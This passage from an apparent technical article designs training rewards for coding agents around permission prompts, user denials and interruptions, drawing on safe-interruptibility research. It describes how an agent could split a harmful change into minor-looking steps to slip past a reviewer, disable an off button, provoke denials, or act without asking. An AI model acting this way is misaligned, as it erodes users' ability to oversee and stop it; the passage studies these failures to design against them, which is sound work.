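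For training, the trainer would also need to record whether the agent had asked first. The reward could then subtract points in proportion to the harm, but only for actions that the user neither requested nor approved. The agent would lose no points for a denied request to install `pendulum`, a few for installing a package without asking, and many for deleting production data without asking.

The reviewer shouldn't see the user's answer. Otherwise, it may score actions lower because they were denied, which would bring back the penalty on denials. It should also see only the information available to the agent at the time, so that the agent doesn't lose reward for breaking a rule nobody had written down. However, the reviewer will then miss legitimate objections that only the user could have raised.

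Reviewing every action takes a lot of work, but a random sample can be enough because the agent can't predict which actions will be reviewed. If the trainer reviews one unasked action in 20 and multiplies the charge by 20, the average charge stays the same. The threshold for each reviewed action rises from 0.08 to 1.6 with the denial penalty, and from 0.01 to 0.2 without it. Rarer, larger charges make training noisier, so the trainer needs more sessions.

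A model used as a reviewer has the same weakness as one that judges requests. For example, an agent may learn to split a harmful change into steps that each look minor, so the reviewer needs to see the whole sequence. Having people review samples is a useful check here too. People also overlook dangerous commands, but a paid reviewer has time to read them, unlike a developer who wants to continue working.

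### Learning from what the user writes

A developer who refuses `pip install pendulum` and writes "we don't add libraries" gives much more information than a refusal alone. Hint-based learning and self-distillation, described earlier, can use such messages to change the probability of individual tokens.

The reason also applies to commands other than the one refused. With the developer's message in the prompt, a capable model should also rate `python -m pip install pendulum` as less appropriate, because it installs the same library.

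Learning from messages would also reduce the harm from interruptions unrelated to mistakes. Kleine Buening and colleagues examined the values their method assigned to tokens in individual conversations. When a user asked the model to rewrite an email to a colleague in a formal tone, informal words such as "Hey" got large negative values. When the user instead asked for the product of two numbers, the values for the email were close to zero. So if a developer stops the agent because they have had enough help and then asks about something else, training should change the agent little.

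But the user's reason for stopping the agent may apply only to one project. In a test with a simulated user, researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, and the model soon reversed its behaviour. That is useful in a personal model, but in a model that thousands of teams share, one team's ban on new libraries would conflict with another team's permission to use them. The trainer should teach the model to look for each project's rules and follow them, and keep the rules in the project's instructions.

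User messages can also teach avoidance directly. A developer who writes "stop asking and just do it" may be giving a reasonable instruction for one session, but a model trained on many such messages could ask less in every session. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that the prompt containing the user's message could also include principles for interpreting it. A trainer could use these principles to exclude complaints about permission requests, but the researchers didn't test this.

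The method needs an explanation, and many refusals come without one. A harness could offer a few choices after a denial, such as "not this package", "not this approach" or "not now". Answering takes a second or two, and the answer would tell the agent what to do next even if nobody trained on it. Users who are tired of prompts will probably pick whatever is quickest, so the trainer should let them skip the question.

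### Corrections from the theory of interruptible agents

Theorists have looked for learning methods that ignore interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong's repaired version of Sarsa, described earlier, updates its table of action values as if nobody had intervened.

A coding agent trained with a policy gradient has no such table. The nearest equivalent would be a separate model that estimates the reward of an uninterrupted session from the repository and conversation just before the user stepped in. The trainer would use this estimate in place of the actual reward. In the asking model, every outcome would then earn about 1, including a denied request and an interrupted action. The agent would be indifferent to asking, and even a tiny penalty per prompt would lead it not to ask. Safe interruptibility only keeps interruptions from biasing what the agent learns, so it doesn't teach the agent to ask.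 The trainer would still need a penalty for interrupted actions that is larger than the penalty per prompt.

The estimate also requires data, and if users refuse a command every time, the logs contain no examples of what happens after an approval. Orseau and Armstrong solve the corresponding problem by having the agent sometimes disregard an interruption, with a probability that shrinks over time. For a coding agent, this would mean occasionally running a command the user had refused, which is unacceptable in a real repository but possible in a copy.

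#### Continuing the session in a copy

Riedl and Harrison propose continuing the interrupted episode in a simulation. When someone presses a robot's off switch, software disconnects the agent from the robot's sensors and motors and connects it to a virtual version of the same surroundings. The agent continues its task there and keeps earning reward, while a person controls the real robot. The agent loses no reward when it is interrupted, so it has nothing to learn from the interruption.

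Returning to the real world is harder, because the person may have moved the robot away from its task. If the agent had to walk back, it would still lose reward. Riedl and Harrison make a duplicate that doesn't learn and let it steer the real robot while the original stays in the simulation. When the duplicate returns to a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, the original's knowledge moves back to the robot.

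They illustrate the approach only in a small grid, where the agent earns 10 points for each step in a goal cell and loses 1 elsewhere. One of their cases is also relevant to a trainer without a simulator. An agent trained without interruptions had no chance to learn to avoid them, and it didn't disable the button when a simulated person began to use it, even though its total reward fell from 9,967 to 5,655.

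For a coding agent, the harness would save a snapshot of the project before every permission prompt. After a denial, the real agent would obey the refusal. A copy of the agent would continue in the snapshot as though the user had approved the command, and the trainer would use the result to set the reward for the request. The trainer would leave the rest of the real session out of this calculation, as Riedl and Harrison do with the robot's return. Behaviour after a denial would need separate training.

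Files are easy to copy, and containers can reproduce installed packages. Databases, paid services and shared branches need realistic substitutes, and the snapshot must not be able to reach the originals. If the session would normally have continued for several turns, someone has to play the user, which Jackson and colleagues consider the hardest part of a coding session to simulate. At a refusal rate of 3%, there would be few extra runs, but the harness would have to be able to take a snapshot at any prompt.

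The copy also has to be as difficult as the real project. Riedl and Harrison point out that an agent would link the button with worse results if the simulation were harder, and might seek interruptions if it were easier. Suppose sessions succeed 80% of the time after an approved command but 95% of the time in the copy, because the substitutes for outside services never fail. A denied request would then be worth more than an approved one, and the agent would gain by provoking denials.

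Even a perfect copy shows only whether the task would have succeeded. If the agent proposes to delete production data and the tests pass afterwards, the request earns full credit. Continued sessions can therefore be used to estimate how much credit the agent lost to a harmless interruption, but a refused command still needs a review of whether it should have run at all.

### Which change suits which event

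The table combines these changes. To use it, the trainer needs a list of gated actions and a log that separates users' decisions from those made by classifiers and fixed rules.

| Event | Effect on the reward | What to learn from |
|---|---|---|
| The user denies a first request for a gated action | No penalty, and credit if the request was justified | The user's reason, if there is one |
| The agent pursues a refused result again | Penalty | The record of commands and their effects |
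| A classifier or fixed rule refuses an action | None from the refusal itself, with the rest of the session kept | Later review of the action |
| The user interrupts to correct the agent | No fixed penalty | The correction |
| The user interrupts because they have had enough help or changed the requirements | None, with an estimated reward for the unfinished work | Nothing |
| The user stops an unasked action | Penalty | The action and the user's next message |
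| An unasked action runs to the end | Charge, adjusted for the share that the record misses | The record of effects and random review |
| The user approves a request | The usual reward for the task, minus the cost of the prompt | Random review for dangerous commands |
| The agent asks a clarifying question | A small cost | Whether the answer improved the result |
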